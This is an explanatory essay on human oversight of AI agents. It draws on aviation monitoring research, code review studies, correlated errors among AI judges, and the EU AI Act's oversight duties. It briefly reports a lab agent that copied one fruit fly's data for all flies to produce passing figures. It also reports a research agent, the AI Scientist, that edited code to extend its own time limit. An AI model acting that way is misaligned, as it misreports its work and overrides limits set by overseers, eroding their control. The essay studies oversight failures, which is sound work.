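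This can happen even if the checkers don't influence each other. Suppose 60% of errors are so easy that nobody misses them, and each checker independently misses 62.5% of the rest. Each still misses 25% overall, and together they again miss 15.6%. The misleading VNAV ALT label may be a hard case, since most of the 747 pilots in that study failed to correct the mode and a second pilot might well have failed too.

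Shared expectations can have a similar effect. One airline that Berman observed had a few 737s on which the first officer had to set the pressurisation system by hand after starting the engines. On one flight, the first officer forgot, perhaps because most of the fleet did not need this step. The crew then ran two checklists that covered the same panel and did not notice the mistake. The second checklist added little protection if the pilots saw what they expected to see both times.

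Checkers also fail together when each relies on the other, or when they are under the same pressure, as the crews that continued their unstable approaches may have been. If a first officer notices a mistake but does not mention it, the result is the same as if both pilots had missed it. Adding more people does not remove these problems. In the 2013 crash at San Francisco, more than two pilots were in the cockpit, and none noticed the low airspeed in time.

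### Reviewing an agent's code

A programmer or an agent submits a set of software changes called a pull request, and a reviewer approves it, asks for changes or only comments. Yu and colleagues studied how reviewers of agents' pull requests change with experience. Their data covered 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agents' pull requests. These people wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025 for public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub.

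Reviewers approved 30.1% of requests in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

In the same projects, approval of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June while approval of agents' requests rose, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about all code. The agents' requests did not get smaller either.

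Yu and colleagues consider habituation more likely than justified trust, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. But this would also happen if the agents' code had improved, since better code gives reviewers less to comment on. The study did not measure how many defects got through, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up using the same data, slightly weakens the case for habituation. It found no consistent decline in how varied, technical or constructive the comments were. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but these were about as informative as before. The change in approval also varied, with 52% of reviewers approving more over time and 28% approving less.

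Reviewers often report being stricter with AI-written code. In the survey *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), only 19.2% said they applied the same criteria regardless of who wrote the code. Most had at least one extra requirement before starting a review, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. These requirements may filter out poor submissions, but they do not show how carefully people read the code they accept for review.

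A colleague may also miss the same things as the programmer who ran the agent. If the deletion of the invoice script had gone to review, the colleague would have seen the same tidy summary and passing tests. A second programmer with the same knowledge would probably have added little, but someone from the billing department might have recognised the file name.

### A second AI model as reviewer

Teams can also ask another AI model to review an agent's work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 64 of the errors (43%), while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85 (57%).

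The two models still missed 65 of the same errors, compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Software matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

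Starting a new session may matter too. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), an earlier paper on the same errors, Song found that having a model review its work a second time in the original session gave worse results than one review in a fresh session. But a single review in the original session was not significantly worse than a fresh one.

Studies of AI judges (models that grade answers) have measured shared errors more directly. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, slightly higher than in the illustration. They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

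Choosing models from different companies did not help much. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with a smaller open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download, reduced the correlation to 0.07. But the smaller models were right only about 66% of the time, so one used as a reviewer would probably raise many false alarms.

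Adding more models brings diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would have been expected. Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

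Neither study tested code review, and correlations between AI judges do not measure how often a person and a model miss the same mistake. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, 110 commands got past both the testers and auto mode, compared with about 100 expected if their misses had been independent. Their misses were therefore close to independent, though the testers caught few of the commands.

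## Turning the "pilot not flying" into the "pilot monitoring"

In 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 were approaching Miami when they suspected that part of the landing gear had not extended. They set the autopilot to hold a low altitude while they investigated. According to Mumaw and colleagues, all three crew members became absorbed in the problem, and one of them accidentally bumped the control column, which took the autopilot out of altitude-hold mode. The aircraft descended for several minutes and hit the ground.

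An altitude callout would probably not have saved this crew, because pilots make it on the way to a newly assigned altitude and they had already levelled off. They needed one person to keep watching the flight path while the others dealt with the landing gear. Airlines called the pilot who was not at the controls the "pilot not flying", a title that did not refer to monitoring.

### Uncaught mistakes in 37 accidents

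The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents in the United States, later reviewed 37 major airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which it had found the crew at least partly responsible. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the FAA, reports that the crews made 302 identifiable errors, of which 70 (23%) were failures to monitor or challenge a colleague's mistake. Only procedural errors, such as skipping a checklist, were more common (73).

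Robert Sumwalt, a former airline pilot who joined the NTSB's board, gives further figures from the study in a set of slides, *Inadequate Monitoring and Cross-checking*. He reports that poor monitoring or challenging played a part in 31 of the 37 accidents (84%). In 76% of these failures, the mistake that nobody caught was a cause of the accident.

The 84% figure is less striking because crews that catch a serious mistake usually avoid an accident. Almost any set of accidents involving crew error will therefore include many uncaught mistakes. The study can't show how often monitoring fails on ordinary flights.

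It does show which mistakes crew members left unchallenged. Crews made 51 poor tactical decisions, most often by continuing an unstable approach. Nobody challenged 28 of them, and 20 of those 28 were failures to act. The NTSB suggested that a failure to act is hard to challenge because no event signals when to speak up. The captain may still have seconds or minutes to act, and the first officer may wait in the hope that he will. Questioning a captain's judgement is also more awkward than pointing out a forgotten switch.

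### What the new title required

On 27 February 2003, the FAA replaced "pilot not flying" with "pilot monitoring" in its guidance to airlines. The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2003) explains that it makes more sense to describe pilots by "what they are doing rather than by what they are not doing". Several airlines had already made the change. The FAA reported the airlines' reasons for preferring the new term but gave no measurements of whether it had improved monitoring.

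The NTSB noted in 1994 that airlines' procedures already generally covered monitoring and challenging. But the FAA found that manuals often listed the paperwork, announcements, and landing gear and flap tasks of the pilot not flying, but seldom specified what that pilot should monitor. A pilot could therefore complete every listed task while hardly watching the flight path.

The FAA therefore published example procedures along with the title. Some removed tasks that interfered with monitoring. One airline, for example, stopped requiring an announcement to passengers at 10,000 feet because it occupied one pilot just when controllers were likely to issue a new altitude. Other procedures gave the monitoring pilot something to check the flight against. If a descent was to start later, the pilot flying should say where it would begin. The monitoring pilot then has a definite point at which to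 speak up if the descent hasn't started, which the first officers in the accident study often lacked.

The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) went further by making the pilot monitoring responsible for watching "the current and projected flightpath and energy of the aircraft at all times". Energy here means height and speed combined. The pilot monitoring therefore has to judge both whether the aircraft is on course now and where it will be in a few minutes.

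The FAA also asked airlines to define how large a deviation the pilot monitoring should comment on, what to say and when to take over. The old title, "pilot not flying", implied none of these duties. In the FAA's example, if the pilot flying ignores two calls in a row and safety requires it, the pilot monitoring takes over and abandons the landing.

This guidance is not binding, although the 2017 version took account of pilot monitoring requirements that had been added to the airline regulations. Airlines were also slow to work out what the role involved. In 2017, the FAA noted that their manuals still did not always clearly define the roles of pilot flying and pilot monitoring. Feary and colleagues discussed monitoring with airlines, pilots' unions and researchers for a project they presented in 2020. One person told them, "We don't know what the role of the PM should be", and another asked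 why pilots had to qualify as pilot flying but not as pilot monitoring. About half the airlines assessed the pilot monitoring individually, mostly on technical skills.

### Accidents after 2003

In February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951 crashed while approaching Amsterdam, killing nine people. A faulty radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, had caused the automation to behave unexpectedly. The airspeed fell too low while the pilots were working through the landing checklist and trying to make sense of two contradictory messages about the speedbrakes. As on Eastern 401, a smaller problem had distracted everyone from the flight path.

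Colgan Air flight 3407 crashed in the United States in the same month. The NTSB found that the crew had made monitoring errors and that the airline's procedures did not promote effective monitoring, six years after the FAA had published its examples. Sumwalt's slides describe a long disagreement between the NTSB and the FAA over training. After a business jet crashed in Colorado in 2005, killing eight people, the NTSB asked the FAA to require lessons in monitoring, with opportunities to practise. The FAA replied that its rules on crew teamwork training already covered monitoring.

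The 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco may have been partly due to a failure to speak up. Casner and Schooler treated it as a case of pilots not noticing their low airspeed, but Feary and colleagues list it as a case in which the pilot monitoring knew about a significant deviation and did not tell the pilot flying. Better methods of checking the instruments would not help a pilot who sees the problem and stays silent.

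These accidents show that a crew could have a pilot titled "pilot monitoring" and still lose track of the aircraft's speed. They do not prove that the new title was useless, because airline accidents are too rare to show a modest improvement and nobody compared similar airlines with and without the change.

### Asking a question of the instruments

Mumaw, Billman and Feary think part of the problem is how the industry describes monitoring. Feary made this point in a presentation to a pilots' union, with slides headed "Monitoring is Not . . . Vigilance" and "Monitoring is Not . . . Effort".

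Mumaw and colleagues distinguish monitoring from watching a single source. They also argue that telling pilots to try harder or stay vigilant will not work, because no pilot with so many competing demands can attend to the flight path throughout a working day. In its 2017 guidance, the FAA lists "remaining vigilant" among the signs of effective monitoring, but it acknowledges in the same chapter that the human brain has difficulty with sustained vigilance.

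They describe monitoring as making sense of a situation. A pilot combines general knowledge, such as how quickly the aircraft slows down or what each autopilot mode does, with current information to form what they call a situation model, a picture of this particular flight. The pilot uses the model to form expectations about what the instruments should show, and turns gaps in the model into questions. The pilot then looks for the answers, compares them with the expectations, and acts or revises the model.

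In one of their examples, an aircraft arriving into San Francisco is cruising at 31,000 feet and has to cross a waypoint called LOZIT at or below 16,000 feet. The autopilot is due to start the descent by itself, but a controller asks the crew to stay at cruise altitude until further notice. The aircraft will now be above its planned path, so the pilot has to work out how long it can stay at 31,000 feet and still meet the restriction.

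By the rule of three nautical miles for every thousand feet, the pilot needs about 45 miles to lose 15,000 feet. The point 45 miles before LOZIT becomes what Mumaw and colleagues call a decision gate. If the aircraft is 65 miles from LOZIT and covering eight miles a minute, the crew have two and a half minutes before they reach the gate. The pilot now knows to watch the distance to the gate and the wind, since a tailwind would bring the gate closer. Slowing down keeps more options open. The crew should work out beforehand what to tell the controller if they reach the gate without permission to descend.

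Suppose permission comes just in time. The pilot expects the mode label to change to VNAV SPD, in which the automation controls speed while the aircraft is off its planned path. The pilot also expects the height above that path to shrink quickly with the speedbrakes out, and the label to return to VNAV PTH once the aircraft is nearly back on the path. If the height hardly shrinks, something the pilot assumed was wrong. For example, the wind may be stronger than forecast. The crew may then have to fly faster to descend more steeply, or tell the controller that they cannot comply.

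The crew can also share the expectation. In an example from Feary and colleagues, the pilot flying asks the pilot monitoring to speak up if the aircraft is not back in VNAV PTH by 15 miles before the waypoint. The pilot monitoring then doesn't have to decide alone whether a deviation is worth mentioning.

This account helps explain why so many of the 747 pilots looked at the VNAV ALT label and did nothing. They may not have been asking whether that mode would start the descent.

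It also fits the eye-tracking evidence that no single way of scanning the instruments is best. In one study of 51 pilots that Feary and colleagues cite, 60% kept looking back to a central instrument and 30% scanned the panel in a circle, and the two groups did not differ strongly in skill.

The descent example comes from interviews with ten highly experienced pilots. People often describe their own thinking as more orderly than it was, so the interviews are better evidence of what good monitoring could look like than of what these pilots usually do.

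### Trying to teach it

Mumaw and colleagues reviewed studies from aviation, surgery, air traffic control, driving and sport to find out whether training could help. They found almost no training programmes that dealt only with monitoring. The most useful studies taught people which information mattered in a particular situation. Drivers, for example, learned where hazards were likely to appear. Training people where to look worked in sport, but the researchers thought athletes' tasks were too different from a pilot's. They recommended teaching pilots a concept, briefing them, letting them apply it in a simulator and then discussing how it went.

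The team then tested a one-hour lesson on 19 Boeing 737 first officers (Billman, Mumaw and colleagues, 2021, *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance*). Each acted as pilot monitoring on two simulated flights before the lesson and two after it. The captain was secretly working for the researchers. He followed a script that included mistakes, such as asking for more flap while the aircraft was too fast, and did little to solve problems unless prompted. The four flights contained 15 challenges, each requiring a specific response.

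The lesson introduced the cycle of question, evidence and action. The pilots applied it to the flights they had just flown, and practised deciding what to tell the other pilot. Their average score rose from 2.80 to 3.23 on a scale from 1 to 4. Thirteen pilots improved, five got worse and one stayed the same. They successfully handled 103 challenges, up from 80, out of about 140 planned in each half.

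Pilots who started with one pair of flights improved from 2.51 to 3.19, while those who started with the other pair improved only from 3.17 to 3.28. The first pair seems to have been harder, so the first group moved on to easier flights and the second to harder ones. Averaging the two changes cancels out most of the effect of difficulty and leaves a gain of about 0.4 points.

The lesson may not explain all of the improvement. No group flew all four flights without the lesson, and the first two flights were themselves practice. The pilots also flew with the same captain again, whom they had good reason to distrust by then. The second test took place on the same day, so it did not measure what they would remember months later.

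After the lesson, pilots still took about as long to deal with a challenge successfully (97 seconds on average) as before it (103 seconds). Pilots with more flying hours tended to score slightly worse before the lesson, though with only 19 people this could easily be chance.

The researchers also tested whether the flight director, the steering cue on the primary flight display, stops the pilot monitoring from looking elsewhere. They switched it off on that pilot's display for half the flights. On the final approach, pilots spent 49% of the time looking at the primary flight display with the cue off and 41% with it on. The researchers had predicted the opposite, but the difference was not statistically significant. Performance was almost identical (3.05 with the cue off and 3.02 with it on), although none of the challenges took place on the final approach, where the researchers had expected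 the cue to matter most.

Two conference papers followed in 2025. In *Initial Measures Show Web-Delivered Learning Module Improves Pilots' Monitoring & Anticipation*, Billman, Corry and colleagues gave 38 airline pilots an online tutorial. The pilots' scores on multiple-choice questions rose from 53.9% before the tutorial to 80.0% two days after it. The largest gain, 33.7 percentage points, was on concepts the tutorial introduced that pilots were unlikely to know already. Scores on questions about managing height and speed rose by 21.2 points. The pilots clearly learned the material, but the study again had no control group, and the researchers had not yet tested whether the tutorial changed what pilots do in a simulator.

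The other trial provides better evidence because it compared two kinds of training. *A Training Study to Improve Monitoring During A Go-Around* (Mumaw, Villa and colleagues, 2025) examined the manoeuvre in which a crew abandons a landing and climbs away. Sixteen 737 first officers each monitored eight go-arounds before a lesson and eight after it. A pilot working with the researchers flew half of the go-arounds badly. Eight participants received a lesson much like current airline training, which focuses on required callouts and actions. The other eight learned how the aircraft and its automation should behave at each stage, which indications matter most and when to act.

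The pilots who had learned what to expect did significantly better on five measures. They were better at calling out how the other pilot was flying, and the period of poor flying was shorter. Practice alone cannot explain this, since both groups had the same amount. But each group had only eight pilots, the trial covered a single manoeuvre, and the researchers were testing their own theory.

### Knowing what to look for, and remembering to look

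Casner and Schooler's results cast doubt on whether training can turn people into reliable monitors. The 747 pilots in their study were very experienced and knew exactly what to say, yet they missed a quarter of the callouts.

The two views still agree that nobody can pay uninterrupted attention to a flight and that appeals to diligence are unlikely to help. Mumaw and colleagues cite Casner and Schooler for the idea that pilots may be able to keep their minds from wandering during a short period they know is important. If so, a pilot who can work out when the next important period begins can concentrate then.

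They disagree about how much training can still improve monitoring. NASA's trials show that pilots can get better at recognising a problem and speaking up about it. But the simulator flights presented a new problem every few minutes, so the trials hardly tested whether pilots would remember to monitor during a long, quiet flight.

Expectations do not remove that difficulty. A decision gate 45 miles before a waypoint, like a callout, only works if the pilot thinks of it at the right moment. The 747 pilots often failed to do this when they were busy or daydreaming. Saying the gate aloud lets a second person remember it too, though the same thing can distract both pilots, as on Eastern 401. Training in what to expect is therefore most likely to help with problems that pilots see but misjudge or do not mention. It is less likely to help with problems they never look for because they are thinking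 about something else.

### Appointing a "human in the loop"

Companies often say that an AI system has a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves or oversees what it does. Like "pilot monitoring", this is a title that can be assigned easily. It may be useful because it makes clear whose job it is to oversee the system, but it does not specify what that person should check or when they should step in.

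A procedure can do that. For the agent that deleted eleven files, it might require the programmer to read every file name before approving a deletion and to stop the agent if anything looks doubtful. A conscientious programmer could follow this procedure exactly and still approve deleting the invoice script.

To catch the mistake, the programmer would have to know the system well enough to expect that some scripts run from outside the project. They would also need the habit of asking what else might use these files before reading the agent's answer. Airlines were using the title "pilot monitoring" in 2003, but NASA researchers were still testing ways to teach monitoring in 2025.

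## A biology laboratory, the EU AI Act and oversight in name only

Passi and Singh did some of their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks. The team writes a task, runs an agent on it, and then examines the output and logs. One faulty analysis passed the team's first check, even though these researchers know the science, expect agents to make mistakes, and so should supervise agents better than most users. Another kind of error leaves almost no visible sign.

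### One fly in place of the group

In one task, the agent had to compare the forward speed of fruit flies in a video when a small LED was on and when it was off. Tracking software estimated each fly's speed in every frame. The laboratory usually calculates each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then averages across the flies.

The agent produced a tidy file with figures close enough to the correct ones to pass, and the team initially thought the agent had succeeded. When they checked how it had produced the figures, they found that it had copied data from one fly, whose speeds happened to be close to the group average, and used it for all the others. Passi and Singh describe the result, in a phrase from their fieldwork, as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

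The method matters even when it produces the right average. Suppose five flies speed up by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 millimetres per second when the light comes on. The average is 6, and an agent that copies the third fly's figure five times also gets 6. But in the copied data every fly reacts identically, while the strongest real reaction was five times the weakest. With another group of flies, the agent might copy an unusually high figure and get the average wrong too.

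### Labels one frame out

Ryo, the project's lead researcher, described an error that sometimes occurs in a different task. The agent has to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as stance, when the leg is on the ground, or swing, when it is in the air. One way to do this is to calculate the leg's speed from its position, smooth the signal, and label everything above a threshold as swing. The agent also needs a second file that shows when the fly was walking, because flies also move their legs when grooming.

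The agent can introduce errors when it passes data between two programming languages. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1, so an agent that overlooks this can shift every label by one frame. The code still runs, and the graph still looks normal. If a leg switched between stance and swing every ten frames, one frame in ten would have the wrong label.

Ryo's quick check of the analysis was to plot the left and right front legs and see whether they moved in opposite directions, as a walking fly's legs do. This can reveal that something went wrong early on, but it misses labels that are one frame out, because the legs still alternate. A more direct check would be to give the agent an artificial recording for which the researchers already know the correct label in every frame.

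The episodes show how a failure can stay hidden, but Passi and Singh chose them to illustrate an argument and do not count how often either error occurs.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight requires knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. Knowledge means understanding what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. Observation means being able to see and interpret the agent's intermediate steps, assumptions and results. Control means being able to direct the agent, for example by limiting its tools or requiring approval for certain actions. Timely intervention means stopping or correcting the agent before errors build up, and it depends on the other three.

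When the agent copied one fly's data, the researchers did not see it at first. They knew the right method and could have rerun the task, but the output file did not show which method the agent had used. They found out only by going through the record of its work. This was a test, so they were in time, but in a real study the figures might already have been published.

The one-frame shift is also hard to detect by observation, so whether anyone looks further depends on what they know. Ryo knew about the two numbering systems, so he had reason to be suspicious. A biologist who had used only one of the languages could look at the same graph and see nothing wrong.

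The laboratory found control harder to get right. The team debated how much of the scientific method to put in the agent's instructions. Detailed instructions can rule out known mistakes, but one supervisor worried that they would "smuggle a solution" into the task, and the test would no longer measure what the agent could do. In everyday use, someone who has to write out every step saves less work by delegating.

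A system can also weaken people's control by changing the limits they set. Passi and Singh describe tests of the AI Scientist, a research agent that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. Users could limit how long an experiment ran, but when experiments took too long, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

In the products Passi and Singh observed, builders focused mostly on intervention, and sometimes control, at the expense of knowledge and observation. Passi and Singh think this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. This helps explain how oversight becomes nominal, since a prompt looks like supervision even when the person answering it cannot judge the action.

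### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants. The Act divides the duties between providers, who supply a system, and deployers, who use it in their work.

A coding agent that tidies up a software project would not normally be high-risk. But an agent that a company creates to sift CVs would be high-risk, according to the Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), and the company could have a provider's duties. The agent would still be high-risk if a person checked its decisions. The law firm Hogan Lovells warns that general-purpose agents could also come under these rules if their documentation does not consistently exclude high-risk uses.

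*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

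The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' duties. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk, they must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

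As of December 2026, neither article applies, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

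The Omnibus weakened a general duty to train staff but left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. People who oversee high-risk systems will still need "necessary" competence under Article 26.

### What the law secures and what it assumes

The two articles touch on all four of Passi and Singh's conditions, but in varying detail:

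| Condition | What the law requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | An understandable system and a competent, trained overseer | How much competence is enough and how to test it |
| Observation | Means to monitor the system and interpret its output, and stored logs | Which intermediate steps an overseer must see, and how much time they get to examine them |
| Control | Power to reject or reverse output and to stop the system | Which tools and data an agent may use |
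| Timely intervention | A way to stop the system, and authority for the overseer | Whether the overseer will notice a problem in time |

The law is most specific about control. It requires support for knowledge and observation but sets no minimum for either, and it largely relies on the assumption that an overseer with the right tools will notice a problem in time. An overseer could have every power on the list and still accept the shifted labels. A regulator might argue that a system whose failures nobody can detect violates Article 14's general requirement for effective oversight. The European Commission must issue guidelines on both articles, but its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk.

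Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this duty is hard to enforce and that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Context includes conditions the deployer controls, such as how much other work the overseer has.

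Awareness may not help people catch silent failures. In Skitka's flight simulation, warnings did not help people notice events that the automation had failed to announce. The shifted labels are a similar case, because nothing prompts the overseer to look for a problem.

McClune (2026) complains in an opinion article, *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, that nobody says who the overseer should be or how to enforce the requirement. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise oversight as they choose, but the complaint about enforcement goes too far. Under the amended Act, the EU's AI Office can inspect premises, question staff and fine companies that supply a system built on their own general-purpose model, with some exceptions. Proving that an overseer lacked the "necessary" competence could still be difficult.

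### Who takes the blame

If the deletion of the invoice script delayed a month's payments, the company's records would show that the agent had asked for permission and the programmer had given it. A manager might well blame the programmer, even though the prompt had shown only a delete command and eleven file names.

Passi and Singh warn that users in this position can become "moral crumple zones", people better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm. The term comes from Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), a study of accidents involving automated systems. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's comparison, the nearest person protects the technology by taking the blame.

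A person can be partly at fault and still be blamed more than they deserve. The programmer might have searched the company's other systems for references to the eleven files. A scientist who published the copied fly's figures without checking the agent's method would also deserve some criticism, since the record was available. It would be less fair to blame someone who had two minutes to review a log that takes half an hour to read.

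The duties in Articles 14 and 26 fall on providers and deployers, so a company cannot meet them by shifting responsibility to an employee. But it can still discipline that employee, and assigning oversight to a named person makes it easier to decide whom to blame.

### Why name someone at all

Naming a responsible person can be useful even before the tools are good enough. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations have to assign people to oversight and train them, because it does not arise by accident. Someone who will have to answer for the agent's mistakes has more reason than anyone else to complain that its logs are unreadable, and may push for better tools.

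The history of the "pilot monitoring" title is consistent with this, since the FAA described the role more fully in later guidance. But accidents also pressured the FAA to improve monitoring, so the title may not have caused the change.

Pressure from a named person is more likely to work if that person can refuse to approve the agent's output until the log is readable. Resources matter too. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a code under which developers of general-purpose AI models must say who is responsible for managing the most serious risks and give those people appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. This list is more specific than the "necessary support" in Article 26, but it concerns risk management at AI developers rather than the daily checking of an agent's work.

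Imperfect review also catches real mistakes. The laboratory discovered the copied data because its researchers went back and checked. Anthropic's testers and the participants in the Python experiment caught only a minority of errors, but even that is worthwhile if there is no other safeguard.

The benefit is smaller when another check already catches most of the same errors, as auto mode did in Anthropic's experiment. Weak review can make things worse if a company uses it to justify giving an agent more access or dropping an automatic check. A company can reasonably appoint a reviewer early, but it should not relax its other safeguards until it has evidence that the reviewer catches mistakes.

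### How to recognise nominal oversight

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. That is the right standard. Serious failures may be too rare for a company to measure this effect directly, but it can look for earlier signs.

One question is whether the overseer has any real power. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart shows who has the job but not what they can do. Passi and Singh recommend specifying who can halt an agent, withdraw its passwords and other credentials, order a rerun or challenge a result before anyone uses it. An auditor could ask when someone last used one of these powers. If no one ever has, there may have been no need, but the overseer should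 at least be able to demonstrate how to stop the agent.

Simple arithmetic is enough to check workload. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, reading them would take about half an hour, so someone checking 20 such answers a day would need ten hours for the reading alone. A good summary or a sample of the logs could make the job manageable. Without either, the company should know in advance that nobody will read the full record.

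An auditor can also ask the reviewer how the agent reached its result. Someone who had properly reviewed the fruit fly analysis could say how many flies went into the average. A signed form is weaker evidence, since even airline pilots sometimes answer checklist items without looking. The reviewer may not have done the work at all. McClune cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

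High approval rates are ambiguous, as the Claude Code figures showed. The share of planted mistakes that reviewers catch is more informative, and repeating the test would show whether their checking skills were fading. Some of the planted mistakes should be faulty methods that still lead the agent to a correct answer.

Oversight is also probably nominal if, after a failure, the company only tells the reviewer to be more careful, without changing the agent's access, the display or the workload. Passi and Singh advise organisations to decide beforehand what counts as an incident, and to include faulty methods as well as security breaches. A laboratory that recorded only wrong answers would not have recorded the copied fly.

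## How far supervising an agent resembles monitoring a flight

A pilot who answers a checklist item without looking seems to be making the same mistake as a reviewer who signs off on an agent's work without reading it. Decades of cockpit research should apply to people who supervise agents if both lapses come from the limits of human attention, but much of it may not if they come from the way airliners and airlines work.

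### The case for carrying the findings over

Abigail Sellen and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft argue in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* that four problems from aviation apply to AI. People are poor at watching for rare events, struggle to take over work they have not been following, lose skills they do not use, and trust automation too readily. These problems also occur outside aviation. Drivers using adaptive cruise control, for example, can become less aware of hazards and slower to respond to them.

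Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that supervising agents weakens the skills it requires. Someone who hands work to an agent gets less practice at looking for evidence, doubting a first answer and learning the subject, which makes the agent's work harder to judge. A capable agent also rarely needs correcting, so the supervisor loses track of what it is doing and may start approving any explanation that reads fluently.

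An autopilot does not change when pilots stop checking it, but an AI agent can change when its users do, because developers often use people's reactions to train and evaluate models. If developers count a tired user's approval as a success, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes careless approval more likely.

Some evidence for the loss of skill comes from medicine. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes doctors and members of Lufthansa's flight safety department, cites an observational study of endoscopists who regularly used AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. When these doctors worked without the AI, their detection rate was six percentage points lower.

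But the endoscopists were doing the work with AI's help, so the study is better evidence about relying on AI than about supervising it. A programmer who reads an agent's code closely might even learn from it. Mitchell and colleagues also do not measure whether careless approvals change how models behave.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. That difference is real, but it does not show that people can't adapt. Experienced Claude Code users have already changed how they supervise, though nobody knows whether they catch more mistakes as a result.

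People supervising agents probably have much the same human limits as pilots. But each cockpit finding also reflects pilots' working conditions, many of which are different for agent supervisors.

### Knowing the right answer in advance

Pilots usually know what the instruments should show before they look at them. For example, the aircraft arriving at San Francisco had to cross LOZIT at or below 16,000 feet, whoever was flying it.

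An instruction to "tidy up" a software project contains no such number. Mitchell and colleagues point out that long texts and code often have no single correct version to check against. Medicine has a similar problem. Ong and colleagues note that patients, unlike standardised aircraft, vary and make their own choices. An opinion article, KevinMD's *AI in medicine vs aviation* (2026), adds that in the hardest cases people may disagree about the goal itself.

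The 747 pilots knew at which altitudes to make callouts and exactly what to say, so their 25% miss rate measures how often people fail to carry out a known check at the right time. Supervisors of agents seldom have such a well-defined check, so the 25% figure is not a useful estimate of how much they will miss.

The finding on mode changes applies more strongly to supervising agents. Pilots looked at the VNAV ALT label without acting on it, even though their flight plan included the descent that this mode would prevent. An agent's supervisor often has no such plan and must first work out what the result should look like.

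Some of an agent's work can be checked against a definite figure, as an altitude can. If an agent does a company's bookkeeping, for example, its totals should match the bank statement. Pilots also face questions of judgement, such as whether to continue a difficult approach. The NTSB's finding that crews often left poor decisions unchallenged may therefore be more relevant to agents than the callout study, although the finding comes only from flights that ended in accidents.

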